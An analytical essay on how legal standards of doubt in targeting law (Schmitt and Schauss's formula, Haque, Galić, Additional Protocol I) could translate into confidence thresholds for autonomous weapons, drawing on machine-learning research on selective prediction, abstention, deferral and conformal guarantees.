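Corn's standard meets much of the demand for predictability because it has short, simple steps that depend on the type of target and the setting, not on how much the commander wants to destroy the target. Its weakness is the second step, which relies on probable cause. American courts do not require probable cause to reach even odds, so an army could bomb a house that was more likely than not a civilian home. That is hard to reconcile with a presumption that the house is civilian.

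Schmitt and Schauss let the standard vary with the value of the target as well:

1. The law of war balances military necessity against humanity, most openly in the rule of proportionality.
2. An attack on a doubtful target brings a military gain if the target is lawful and harm to protected people or objects if it is not.
3. The attacker should discount each of these by the chance that it will not happen.
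4. The attack is lawful, as far as the target's identity is concerned, if the discounted gain exceeds the discounted harm.

They express this as an inequality. Let *p* be the probability that the attacker has identified the target correctly, *k* the probability that the strike kills it, and *n* the strength of the link between that death and the effect the attacker wants. *V* is the value of that effect, and *H* is the weight of the harm if the target is in fact protected. The attack may go ahead if

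V × p × k × n > H × (1 − p) × k

A bomb is about as likely to kill a farmer as a fighter, so for an individual *k* cancels out, which leaves

p ÷ (1 − p) > H ÷ (n × V)

The left side is the odds that the target is lawful. The right side falls as the target becomes more valuable, so the attacker needs less certainty to attack a more valuable target. Suppose killing the target is certain to bring about the desired effect, so *n* is 1. The attacker must then be more than 80% sure that the target is lawful if the effect is worth a quarter as much as the harm of a mistake, but only more than 20% sure if it is worth four times as much.

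The second figure illustrates the main objection to this approach. At 21%, the person is almost four times as likely to be protected as not, yet the attacker is still permitted to kill them. As *V* increases, the required probability approaches zero. *Killing in the Fog of War* (Haque, 2012) makes the same objection to balancing approaches in general, arguing that they would let soldiers intentionally kill people who were probably, or even almost certainly, civilians.

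Schmitt and Schauss stress that their formula is a way of thinking and that nobody should apply it mechanically. This is a fair warning about false precision, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the same reasoning without numbers still favours killing a probable civilian if enough is at stake.

A better reply is that the law already accepts civilian deaths in exchange for military advantage. Under the rule of proportionality, a commander may destroy an ammunition depot knowing that the blast will probably kill a passer-by, so it may seem odd to forbid a strike that carries only a chance of killing a civilian. But the passer-by is not the target. The law forbids making civilians the object of attack whatever the advantage, and a weapon aimed at a man who is probably a farmer is probably aimed at a civilian. The analogy assumes that the ban on attacking civilians allows the same trade-off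 as the rule on incidental harm, which the objector denies.

The best reply to this objection comes from Schmitt's other writing. In 2023 Schmitt described an affirmative obligation to conclude that the target is a military objective, and nobody can honestly conclude that about a target that is probably civilian. In a 2016 article with Oona Hathaway and Marty Lederman, Schmitt also argued for a presumption of civilian status whenever the preponderance of the evidence points that way or the officer is not fairly confident that the person is a lawful target. This answers the objection, but only by adding a minimum level of certainty to the sliding scale. Military value could then justify attacking despite some doubt only if that minimum were met.

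Haque's own proposal starts with such a floor, based on the moral view that killing an innocent person is worse than failing to prevent a death. Mistakenly shooting a farmer is therefore worse than mistakenly sparing a bomber who then kills, even if the same number of people die. Haque concludes that a soldier must at least reasonably believe that a person is a combatant before attacking, however much is at stake. In a later book, Haque required the evidence that the person is a combatant to clearly outweigh the evidence against, and to be substantial enough to justify forming a belief at all. Three blurred images might all suggest a rifle but still be too weak to meet the second requirement.

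The required certainty rises above the minimum as the danger of holding fire falls. Schmitt and Schauss report Haque's example of three armed men. If the men currently threaten nobody, a soldier must be reasonably *convinced* that they are insurgents. If they are about to attack a similar number of people, he need only be reasonably *confident*. The minimum, a reasonable *belief*, is enough only if they are about to attack a substantially larger number. These grades are hard to tell apart in a firefight. Schmitt and Schauss also object that Haque brings moral philosophy into a question that existing law should settle.

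Ferzan raises a different objection, that using the difference between killing and letting die to raise the standard counts it twice if it has already helped to set the minimum. That may well be right about Haque's reason for the increase, but it doesn't affect the other reason for demanding more in some cases, which is that some attackers have the time and equipment to find out more.

On balance, a standard that can rise with the circumstances but never fall below a fixed minimum seems better than a single threshold or a variable standard with no minimum. A single threshold low enough for an ambush would be far too lax for a strike that a headquarters had planned for weeks. A variable standard with no minimum permits attacks on people who are probably civilians, which reverses the presumption in Articles 50 and 52. *Galić* is consistent with this approach, since it requires a reasonable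 belief in every case and makes reasonableness depend on the attacker's circumstances. The British declaration fits less well, at least on the broad reading. An engineer would still have to turn "reasonable belief" into a number.

### The man beside the road

In the example of the man with the shovel, suppose insurgents have planted two bombs on this stretch of road in the past month. A patrol is due at dawn. The drone can stay overhead for another three hours, and the patrol has a working radio.

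Almost every standard forbids firing at this point. The ICRC's commentary would require another look, which is easy to arrange. Under the American manual, the man is presumed to be a civilian, and digging at night on a dangerous road is only weak evidence against him. Whether he is "more likely than not" planting a bomb depends on facts the camera can't show, such as how many farmers in the district work on their ditches at night. Under Haque's standard, the operator would have to be convinced before firing, because the man poses no immediate threat.

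The formula gives the same answer because Schmitt and Schauss measure the value of the effect, not the importance of the target in the abstract, a point the formula's critics tend to overlook. For example, a communications link is worth less to an attacker if the enemy has a backup. If the operator can radio the patrol to stop and have engineers check the road in daylight, killing the man adds little to the patrol's safety, so *V* is small and the required certainty is high.

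Suppose instead that the patrol is two minutes away and its radio has failed. The camera shows the man lowering something into the hole and running a line from it towards a wall. Most of the standards would now allow the operator to fire, because the evidence is stronger, there is no time to improve it, and wrongly holding fire could kill the whole patrol. Corn would require a preponderance of the evidence, and the line to the wall is probably enough to meet that standard. Even standards that sound as different as "substantial doubt" and "reasonable certainty" might lead to the same decision here.

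The positions lead to different results only if the evidence stays weak while the danger grows. If there were no object and no line, and the patrol were two minutes from a man who is probably a farmer, the unlimited version of the formula might permit the shot, since twelve soldiers are at risk against one civilian. The broad reading of the British declaration might permit it too. Haque, Ferzan and the *Galić* test would forbid it, and so would Schmitt's 2016 test, because the operator lacks grounds to believe that the man is a lawful target. The operator could still try a warning shot well clear of him, or anything else that might stop the patrol.

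If the man picks up his shovel and walks away, the time limit on direct participation matters. States and scholars disagree about when a civilian who has planted a bomb regains protection, but killing him at that stage would not remove any bomb from the road.

Much of the difference between these versions doesn't show in the picture of the man. A drone that applied a sliding standard would need information about where the patrol was, whether anyone could reach it and how long the drone could wait. With a fixed minimum, the drone could at least determine when to hold fire without that information, provided it could estimate how likely the man was to be a farmer.

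## How machine learning decides when not to answer

Once the drone has estimated how likely the man is to be a farmer, it still needs a rule for deciding what to do. Engineers have worked on such rules since the 1950s, mostly for systems that read, sort or diagnose. Their main approach is selective prediction, in which a model answers only the cases that pass a confidence test and abstains on the rest.

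*Abstaining Machine Learning* (Schuster, 2024) explains the idea with a classifier, in this case software that sorts tumours into benign and malignant. The classifier has learned from old samples with known diagnoses how measurements, such as the perimeter of the cell nuclei, relate to each class. Suppose it calculates a probability of each class for every new tumour. An ordinary classifier reports the more likely class even if the split is 51 to 49. A selective classifier can also return the sample without a diagnosis, so that a pathologist can examine it.

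### Chow's rule

Whether sending a sample to a pathologist is worthwhile depends on the penalty for doing so. Suppose that penalty is *d*, the penalty for a wrong diagnosis is 1, and a correct diagnosis has no penalty. Let *p* be the probability of the more likely class.

1. If the software answers, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is 1 − p.
2. If it abstains, the cost is d, whatever the tumour turns out to be.
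3. It should therefore answer only if 1 − p is no greater than d.
4. Rearranged, it should answer only if p ≥ 1 − d.

If a referral is a fifth as bad as a wrong diagnosis (*d* = 0.2), the threshold is 80%. If the pathologists have time to spare and *d* falls to 0.05, the threshold rises to 95%. With two classes, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 50%, so a referral is never worth making when *d* is above 0.5.

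This is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow first derived in 1957, according to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019). Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) shows that one can calculate an optimal system's error rate from how often it rejects cases.

The simple version treats both kinds of wrong diagnosis as equally bad. The general version, which Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, set out, compares the cost of abstaining with the lowest expected cost of any answer. Suppose a missed cancer costs 10, a false alarm costs 1 and a referral costs 0.5. For a tumour that is 92% likely to be benign, the answer "benign" has an expected cost of 0.8 and "malignant" one of 0.92, so the software should refer it. With these costs, it needs to be 95% sure before it reports a benign tumour but only 50% sure before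 it reports a malignant one. (A weapon's designers could weigh wrongful engagements against false aborts in the same way, if they could agree on the costs.)

All of this assumes that the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probability estimates are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

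### Coverage and selective risk

Two figures describe how a selective classifier performs:

coverage = cases answered ÷ all cases

selective risk = wrong answers ÷ cases answered

Suppose the laboratory tests its software on ten tumour samples whose diagnoses it already knows, and ranks them by the software's confidence. In each row, the last two columns give the coverage and selective risk if the software answers for that sample and every sample above it.

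| Sample | Confidence | Correct? | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | Yes | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 96% | Yes | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 93% | Yes | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 90% | Yes | 40% | 0% |
| 5 | 85% | Yes | 50% | 0% |
| 6 | 78% | No | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | 72% | Yes | 70% | 14% |
| 8 | 65% | No | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 60% | Yes | 90% | 22% |
| 10 | 53% | No | 100% | 30% |

If the software answers for all ten samples, it gets three wrong. If it answers for only the top five, it makes no mistakes, but it would have been right about two of the five it returns unanswered, and those two are the equivalent of false aborts.

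Coverage, the share of questions a model answers, and selective risk, its error rate on those answers, mean little separately. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy to one that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first has the lower selective risk, but the second might do just as well if it answered only the 5% it was surest of.

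In the table, withholding sample 9 as well as sample 10 raises the risk from 22% to 25%, because sample 9 was correct. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) shows that raising the threshold never reduces accuracy if and only if no band of confidence has a better record than all the cases above it combined. A violation of this condition among ten samples is probably chance, but in a large dataset it may mean that the confidence score measures the wrong thing. Doku tested film recommendations with a score based on how many past ratings the system had. When the test ratings came from a later period than the training data, raising the threshold reduced accuracy as often as withholding recommendations at random, because a long record of ratings is a poor guide once tastes have changed. Scores that took account of how recent the ratings were, or of disagreement between several models, did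 better but did not fully solve the problem.

Seven of the software's ten answers in the table were correct, so a perfect ranking would put those seven first and reach 70% coverage with no errors. The actual ranking has one error in its top seven. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, trace this kind of gap between ideal and actual performance to five sources: cases that are inherently unpredictable, a model too weak for the task, poor ranking, small samples, and a catch-all category that includes changes in the data after training.

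They also found that rescaling an overconfident model's confidence, a common remedy, does little to close the gap. Rescaling might turn 98% into 90% and 85% into 75%, but it rarely changes the order of the cases, so it usually leaves the last two columns of the table unchanged. Rescaling still matters for Chow's rule, which compares the confidence figure with 1 − d. A threshold of 80% makes little sense if the software is right only 60% of the time when it reports 80% confidence.

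### Three ways to set the threshold

Chow's method assigns a cost to abstaining. In the table, a referral cost of 0.2 sets the threshold at 80%, so the software answers five samples and refers five. The total cost is 1, compared with 3 if it had answered them all. But as Franc and colleagues point out, the referral cost can be hard to state when errors and rejections are measured in different units, such as a patient's health and a pathologist's working hours.

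Another option is to fix the coverage and minimise the risk. This suits a laboratory that cannot estimate the cost of a referral but knows that its pathologist has time for only three samples in ten. The software must then answer seven, so the threshold is 72% and the selective risk is 14%. The laboratory can instead set the highest selective risk it will accept and have the software answer as many samples as possible within that limit. With a limit of 5%, the software answers five samples.

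Franc and colleagues proved that when the true probabilities are known, all three methods choose the answer with the lowest expected loss and give it only if that loss is below a threshold. (Cases exactly on the threshold may need to be decided at random.) The methods differ only in how they set the threshold. A laboratory that sets a limit on risk therefore also implicitly decides how bad a referral is compared with a wrong answer. In the table, the 5% limit puts the confidence threshold above 78% and no higher than 85%. Chow's rule would give the same threshold if a referral counted as between 0.15 and 0.22 times as bad as a wrong answer.

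A limit on selective risk also applies only to an average, so it can allow individual answers that are riskier than the limit. If the laboratory accepts a risk of 15%, the software answers sample 7 even though it estimates a 28% chance that the diagnosis is wrong, because the easy samples above it keep the average down. The duty to verify, by contrast, applies to each target, so an attacker cannot offset a doubtful truck against six obvious ones. Of the three methods, Chow's fits that duty best, because it applies the same test to each case separately.

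### Torn between two answers, or seeing something new

A low confidence score does not show why a model is uncertain. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to abstain. Ambiguity rejection covers cases that could belong to either of two known classes, such as a tumour whose measurements are common in both benign and malignant samples. Novelty rejection covers cases unlike anything in the training data, such as a rare type of tumour, an image from a faulty scanner, or an image someone has altered to mislead the model.

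Chow's rule catches ambiguous samples but can miss novel ones. A classifier with two classes must divide 100% probability between them even if the slide contains no tumour, and it may well put 99% on one of them. Engineers can therefore place a separate filter in front of the classifier to compare each new sample with the training data. Because this filter does not use the classifier's output, it lets through ambiguous samples that resemble the training data but lie between the two classes.

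The two kinds of doubt also call for different remedies. More training data often doesn't resolve ambiguity, because the measurements may lack the information that separates the classes. A further test on the same tumour might supply that information. For a novel case, the laboratory needs someone who can identify the sample, and later perhaps new training examples. The phrase "in case of doubt" in Articles 50 and 52 of Additional Protocol I covers both kinds. A system that applied only a confidence threshold would respond to ambiguous cases but could easily overlook novel ones.

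### Learning to defer

Chow's rule gives every referral the same cost, as if the pathologist were equally good at every case. Learning to defer drops this assumption. The system estimates its own chance of being right about a case, *m*, and the available person's chance, *h*. If the person's time costs *c*, it should hand the case over only when

h − c > m

Suppose the software is 70% likely to read an X-ray correctly and the radiologist on duty is 60% likely. With an 80% threshold, the radiologist would read the X-ray, making a mistake more likely, whereas under the deferral rule the software would read it. If the software is instead 90% likely to be right and the radiologist 98%, the software would read the X-ray under the threshold. Under the deferral rule the radiologist would read it, unless saving the radiologist's time is worth more than eight percentage points of accuracy.

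To estimate *h*, the system needs records of what people answered in past cases. These records are scarce, so researchers have usually simulated the human readings. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) report what they describe as the first test on medical images to use real human readings. They used 324 chest X-rays that up to ten radiologists had read, with and without suggestions from an AI model. The radiologists varied from image to image, so the team pooled their readings into a single artificial expert. On 14 findings, the AI alone was 92.0% accurate, the pooled radiologists 91.9%, and the radiologists with AI suggestions 92.3%.

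Ordinary learning to defer reached 92.0% accuracy, no better than the AI alone. The team then gave the system a third option, handing the case to a radiologist together with the AI's suggestion. Accuracy rose to 97.5%, and the system handed over 38.2% of cases. On two larger datasets, ordinary deferral beat both the AI and the humans, and the third option improved on it, but the team had to simulate the AI and the AI-guided readings for these datasets.

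The gain is large, but it comes from a small dataset and a simulated expert. The system also did equally well when it was given only the condition to look for, without the X-ray or the AI's reading. So it seems to have learned mainly which reader was better at which condition, and very little about which X-rays were doubtful.

Deferral also depends on the person staying the same. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) notes that its analysis assumes fixed conditions of use, and that experts who change their behaviour or become unavailable fall outside it. A system that learned from rested daytime radiologists would have the wrong value of *h* for the one at the end of a night shift, and no use for *h* at all if nobody were on duty. The paper also lists over-reliance on imperfect experts and unclear accountability among the risks. (How people respond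 when a machine hands them a decision is a further problem.)

### What a guarantee promises

The top five answers in the table were all correct, but that is weak evidence that the software makes no mistakes above 85% confidence. A system that was wrong 45% of the time would get five out of five right in about one trial in twenty. Before a laboratory can promise patients a low error rate, it needs to test the software on a larger set of cases with known answers, called a calibration set, and allow for chance in the results.

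According to *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), Geifman and El-Yaniv brought guarantees of this kind to deep neural networks in 2017. The method replaces the error rate observed in the calibration set with an upper bound on the true rate. *SIFT* (2026) gives a version that holds for a calibration set of any size. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the selective risk at the chosen threshold is no higher than the bound. The risk can exceed the bound only if the draw is unlucky, which happens with probability at most δ.

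Suppose the laboratory wants to be 95% sure that at most 1% of the software's diagnoses are wrong. If it tests one threshold, it needs 299 answered calibration cases with no errors. If it wants to choose the best of ten thresholds, it has to split the 5% chance of being wrong about that limit evenly among them, and the number rises to 528.

Conformal prediction instead begins with a set of possible answers. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, explain how to use it to decide when to abstain. The software provisionally labels the new tumour benign and measures how unusual it would be, with that label, compared with earlier samples. If more than 5% of the samples are at least as unusual, "benign" stays in the set. The software then repeats the test for "malignant" and gives a diagnosis only if exactly one label remains. Two remaining labels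 indicate ambiguity and an empty set indicates novelty, which a simple threshold does not distinguish.

Over many patients, the set contains the correct diagnosis 95% of the time. This holds even if the model is poor, as long as the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. A hospital that calibrates its software on adults and then uses it on children breaks this condition.

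Even when the condition holds, the diagnoses can be less than 95% accurate. Suppose the software processes 1,000 tumours and returns both labels for 500 of them and one label for the other 500. A set with both labels always contains the right one, so all of the roughly 50 errors fall on the 500 tumours that received a diagnosis, and about 10% of the diagnoses are wrong. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues report that several earlier papers used incorrect formulas for this error rate. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) points out that selecting cases disrupts exchangeability, so a guarantee for all cases does not carry over to the answered ones without extra work.

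*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) offers two kinds of guarantee. The first limits the total error as a share of all cases, including those on which the model abstains. With a limit of 2% and 1,000 patients, a hospital can expect at most 20 wrong answers, but if the model answers only 40 cases, half of its answers could be wrong. The second limits the average error per answered case. Bai and Jin recommend it for users who want the model to answer only low-risk cases, and a clinician about to rely on a diagnosis would surely want it too. They tested both guarantees on predictions of how long patients would stay in intensive care and on AI-written radiology reports, and the errors stayed close to the chosen limits.

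They also relax the assumption of exchangeability. The guarantee can still hold when the mix of cases changes, for example to include more elderly patients, if the link between measurements and outcomes stays the same and the hospital knows how the mix has changed. If the hospital has to estimate the change, the guarantee holds only approximately, becoming exact as the data grows. The guarantee does not cover changes in the link itself, such as when a new treatment shortens hospital stays.

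### Training a model to abstain

In the methods described so far, a separate test decides whether to abstain after the model has produced an answer. Developers can also build this decision into the model. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) describes two well-known designs. SelectiveNet adds a second output that scores whether to answer. Deep Gamblers adds "abstain" as an extra class, so the model divides its probability between the real answers and abstaining. For language models, developers now often use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. One such method, TruthRL, gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error.

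Zhang and colleagues tested whether this training beats a simple confidence cut-off. They used three sets of factual questions and three language models with seven or eight billion parameters, which they trained with TruthRL and two other abstention methods, R-Tuning and UCPO. They then set the cut-off to allow answers to the same share of questions as each trained model answered, and compared the error rates.

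A cut-off applied to the original models, without further training, already had a lower average risk than R-Tuning and UCPO. TruthRL beat the cut-off by three to four percentage points, but almost all of that advantage came from training that improved the model's answers rather than its decisions about when to abstain. The original model would have got about 84% of the questions TruthRL declined wrong, and the best cut-off did equally well. That cut-off relied on asking the model the same question several times and checking whether the answers agreed in meaning.

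The team therefore trained the same models only to answer correctly, and added a confidence cut-off afterwards. This time a small classifier computed the confidence score from the model's internal activity. The combination's average risk was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, 8.1 lower than R-Tuning's and 9.4 lower than UCPO's. The lead over TruthRL is fragile because it comes entirely from Qwen3-8B. TruthRL was slightly ahead on average on the other two models. The experiment also covered only small models and factual questions.

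On this evidence, training a model to abstain has no clear advantage in accuracy, and it makes the threshold much harder to change. Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining, and in eight of nine settings the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points. With a separate threshold, a user can make the same model more cautious by changing one number. That matters if the required certainty depends on the circumstances, as most of the legal standards allow.

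### Who gets no answer

A single threshold can treat groups very differently. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that a model tends to be less certain about groups that are rare in its training data, so it abstains on them more often. Jones and colleagues found in 2021 that abstention can widen the gap in accuracy between groups and even make a model less accurate for the groups it already served worst, so abstaining more often on a group does not necessarily protect it from wrong answers.

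A recent experiment with bird photographs shows how this can happen. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested three models that classify images by comparing them with written descriptions. The photographs showed land birds and water birds, some against a matching background and some against the wrong one, such as a water bird in a forest. They measured confidence by the margin, the gap between a model's two highest scores, and set one threshold for all images so that each model would answer about 80% of them.

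Coverage in the lowest-coverage group was 13 to 22 percentage points below overall coverage, depending on the model. When the researchers swapped the background behind the same bird, the margin changed, so part of the apparent confidence about the bird came from the background. The extra abstentions did not make the remaining answers safe either. For one of the models, 28.1% of the answers in the worst group were wrong, compared with 22.7% under a reference rule that did not account for groups.

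A different confidence measure, the highest score alone, reduced the coverage gaps to between four and six points but raised overall error by about two. The researchers then tested it on a second collection, with 60 kinds of object in six settings. There it narrowed the gap for two models but not the third, and it raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points for all three. For the third model, adding random noise to the margin worked at least as well.

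Abstention can also make a system fairer. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) cites a proof that a classifier cannot always meet certain standards of fairness if it has to decide every case. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can withhold even a confident prediction if similar people from a favoured group tend to get a better result. The system gives its reason so that a human reviewer can check it. But a designer has to specify in advance which groups to compare. Similarly, the models in the bird experiment never saw the group labels, and the researchers found the uneven coverage only because they had sorted the test photographs by background.

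## From a legal standard to a numerical threshold

An engineer can't enter "reasonable certainty" or "substantial doubt" as a setting in a weapon, because the software requires a number. One way to choose that number is to ask how much worse it is to hit a family's truck than to let an ammunition truck go.

### The two-error rule

Let a false abort have a loss of 1 and a wrongful engagement a loss of *k*, and let *p* be the probability that the truck on the road is a lawful target.

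1. If the weapon strikes, it makes a mistake only if the truck is protected, so the expected cost is k × (1 − p).
2. If it aborts, it makes a mistake only if the truck is lawful, so the expected cost is p.
3. It should therefore strike only if k × (1 − p) < p.
4. Rearranged, it should strike only if p > k ÷ (1 + k).

Equivalently, the odds that the target is lawful must exceed *k*. The rule closely resembles Chow's, except that an abort incurs a loss only if the target was lawful, whereas sending a sample to a pathologist incurs the same loss whatever the tumour turns out to be.

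*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to a civilian problem, in which a system must either keep each donated kidney in the normal sequence of offers or route it outside that sequence. The main results treat wrongly keeping a kidney in sequence as twice as bad as wrongly taking it out, so the system must be at least two-thirds sure before it keeps one in. The paper also tests six other ratios between the two errors, for which the threshold ranges from 10% to 91%. Weapon designers could usefully test several ratios too, so that a reader who disagrees with the chosen one can see how much the threshold depends on it.

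For a weapon, a threshold of 50% means that *k* is 1, 95% means 19 and 99% means 99. No treaty states these numbers, and the national standards for doubt are all in words. The easiest standard to translate into a number is preponderance of the evidence, which lawyers usually read as anything over 50%. Ferzan proposes it as the minimum. A 50% threshold implies that killing the family is exactly as bad as letting the ammunition through. That may be defensible as a minimum, but few people would want it as the normal setting.

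Legal standards are harder to translate into numbers towards the top of the scale. Schmitt and Schauss mention a 2013 American policy that required "near certainty" about the target for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields. Both 95% and 99% are fair readings of that phrase, but 95% implies that a wrongful engagement is 19 times as bad as a false abort, while 99% implies that it is 99 times as bad. Haque would, except in rare cases, require "conclusive reason" to believe that the target is a combatant before a targeted killing of someone who poses no immediate threat. If that means 99.9%, *k* is 999.

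One can calculate an implied *k* for any threshold, but that doesn't mean the threshold came from weighing costs. Haque's minimum, for example, rests on a moral constraint. The difference matters when the stakes change. In Schmitt and Schauss's formula, where the ratio of harm to military value plays the part of *k*, a sufficiently valuable target pushes it below 1 and the threshold below 50%. A designer who wants a fixed minimum must stop *k* from falling that far, whatever the target is worth. (Who should choose *k*, and who pays for the resulting aborts, is a separate question.)

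### The same alarm on two roads

The rule also needs a value for *p*, which depends on both the classifier's accuracy and the share of vehicles in the area that are military. Suppose the weapon's classifier flags 90% of military vehicles and 2% of civilian ones. On a road far behind the front, 50 of every 1,000 vehicles are military. The classifier flags 45 of those and 19 of the 950 civilian vehicles, so a flag is right about 70% of the time. On a road near the front, 500 of every 1,000 vehicles are military. The classifier flags 450 of those and 10 of the 500 civilian vehicles, so a flag is right about 98% of the time.

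With a 95% threshold, the weapon may strike a flagged truck on the front road but not on the rear road, even if the two trucks look identical. A flag from this classifier multiplies the odds that a vehicle is military by 45 (90 ÷ 2), which makes it easy to calculate what share of the traffic must be military for a flag to meet the threshold.

| Threshold | Implied *k* | Military share of traffic needed |
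|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2% |
| 80% | 4 | 8% |
| 90% | 9 | 17% |
| 95% | 19 | 30% |
| 99% | 99 | 69% |

At 99%, even the front road fails.

A minimum level of accuracy doesn't solve this problem. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) describes a hypothetical autonomous weapon whose classifier must be at least 88% accurate overall and which correctly recognises 92% of non-combatants. Suppose an army used it in a crowd of 1,000 people, 50 of them fighters. It would label 76 of the 950 non-combatants as targets, so even if it found every fighter, 60% of its target labels would be wrong. Its overall accuracy would still be 92.4%, which is above the minimum but below the 95% that software would score by labelling everyone a non-combatant.

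Kwik, Zurek and van Engers make a similar point about the law in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*. A weapon that is poor at telling military from civilian objects is not necessarily indiscriminate if its designers meant it for use underwater, where it is unlikely to meet civilians. They also cite the Scud missiles that Iraq fired at Israeli cities during the Gulf War. Many condemned that use, but a missile that inaccurate might still pass a legal review if it were meant only for places without civilians. The ICRC's proposal to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians altogether fits the same arithmetic, since the classifier cannot flag a civilian vehicle if there are none on the road.

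However, the mix of traffic is hard to know and can change quickly. A few hundred fleeing families could make the front road resemble the rear one within an afternoon. *Out of the Loop* (2013), a law article that defends the legality of autonomous weapons, warns that settings based on how people in an area usually live and move may be out of date by the time the weapon attacks. It suggests that operators might adjust the threshold remotely during a mission, for example after reports of displaced civilians. This would help only if the communications link was working and someone had noticed the families.

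Relying too much on the mix of vehicles is also dangerous. If 960 of every 1,000 vehicles on a road are military, a vehicle picked at random is 96% likely to be a lawful target, which exceeds the 95% threshold without any sensor data. But the law requires an attacker to verify the particular vehicle, and one who fires at the first vehicle on the road hasn't done so. Passing the threshold is therefore at most one condition for a lawful strike. Traffic figures can help determine how reliable a sensor match is, but they can't replace one.

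### When to look again

The two-error rule allows only striking or aborting permanently, but Article 57 also allows an attacker to suspend an attack. Suspending delays the attack but gives the attacker time to gather more information, and the same figures can be used to calculate when that information is worth the delay.

Take the 64 flagged vehicles on the rear road, of which 45 are military and 19 civilian, and let *k* be 19, so that each wrongful engagement counts as 19 and each false abort as 1. Striking every vehicle gives a total of 361 (19 wrongful engagements at 19 each), and aborting every time gives 45. Now suppose the weapon can check each vehicle with another sensor that has the same error rates and errs independently. On average, this sensor confirms 40.5 of the military vehicles and 0.38 of the civilian ones. Striking only confirmed targets lowers the total to about 12, of which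 about 7 comes from the remaining risk of wrongful engagements and the rest from false aborts. A vehicle that both sensors flag is 99% likely to be military, so the extra check lets the weapon strike most of the military vehicles it would otherwise have had to leave alone.

The check prevents about half a false abort per vehicle, so it is worthwhile if it does less harm than that. If the only risk is that the truck gets away, the check does no harm, because the weapon would have let the truck go anyway. Delay counts against the check only if it has some other effect, such as exposing the drone to air defences or keeping it from another task. *Out of the Loop* treats feasibility in much the same way, weighing the better identification that an extra aircraft would bring against the risk to that aircraft and its value elsewhere.

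On the front road, waiting does have a downside, because a flagged truck already passes the 95% test and may escape during the check. Striking all 460 flagged vehicles at once gives a loss of 190. Checking them first gives a loss of about 49 if none escapes and 450 if they all do. On these figures, the weapon should check first unless the chance of escape is more than about 35%. So even when a target passes the threshold, firing immediately may be the wrong choice. This fits the duty to verify, which requires doing everything feasible and doesn't end at a particular level of confidence.

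These calculations depend heavily on the assumption that the two sensors make independent mistakes. If the classifier took a farm truck for a military one because of its shape, the same camera will probably make the same mistake ten seconds later, and the second flag adds almost no evidence. It would be better to use a different kind of sensor, or to wait and see whether the truck turns towards the depot or the refugee camp.

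An unmanned weapon can often wait longer than a soldier before firing. *Out of the Loop* points out that such a weapon need not protect its own life, so its designers could have it hold fire until someone shoots at it, or sacrifice it to reveal whether a combatant is present. Haque requires soldiers to accept as much risk as it takes to reach the necessary certainty, or else to hold their fire. That demand is severe for a patrol. If a drone takes the same risk, the only loss may be the drone itself, though losing it can endanger the troops it was protecting.

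### A hundred strikes

Suppose a weapon strikes 100 targets, each 95% likely to be lawful. On average, five of the targets will be unlawful, and if the errors are independent, at least one almost certainly will be. Many selective prediction methods are designed to control this kind of average, whereas the law requires each attack to be judged separately. By that logic, if each of the 100 attacks was lawful on the information available, five errors don't make them unlawful afterwards.

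It would be odd, though, if a foreseeable total of mistaken strikes had no legal relevance. Additional Protocol I sets no limit on that total in a campaign, but the law can more easily be applied to it when the strikes come from one autonomous weapon than when they come from a hundred pilots. In the ICRC's view, the weapon carries out a separate attack each time it selects and engages something, but all of these attacks begin when a person activates it. That person must ensure in advance that every possible strike will comply with the law. A hundred pilots might each accept a 5% chance of a mistake, whereas an officer who activates a weapon to make a hundred such strikes accepts five expected mistakes in a single decision.

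The ICRC acknowledges that views differ on what counts as an attack. If everything the weapon does after activation is a single attack, then all five mistakes belong to that attack, and their total matters even more directly.

Some states and the ICRC also disagree about how to assess military advantage. Ten states, including Britain, France and Germany, have said that attackers should assess it for the attack as a whole and not for isolated parts of it. The ICRC accepts that an army may consider strikes together if they serve a common aim, such as destroying the radars of one air defence system, but otherwise wants each assessed separately. If an army counts the combined advantage of many strikes, it should also count their combined harm.

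The total also helps show whether the probabilities were right. If 20 of the 100 targets turn out to be civilian, the weapon's "95%" was almost certainly wrong, and a commander who knows this can't rely on it for the next strike. Reviewing individual decisions may not reveal this. Just Security cites an investigation by the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal of more than 100 coalition air strikes in northern Iraq in 2016 and 2017. One in five strikes killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition had acknowledged. Many of the deaths appeared to result from flawed or outdated intelligence that confused civilians with combatants, but some of the dead were near a lawful target, so one in five is not the rate of mistaken identity.

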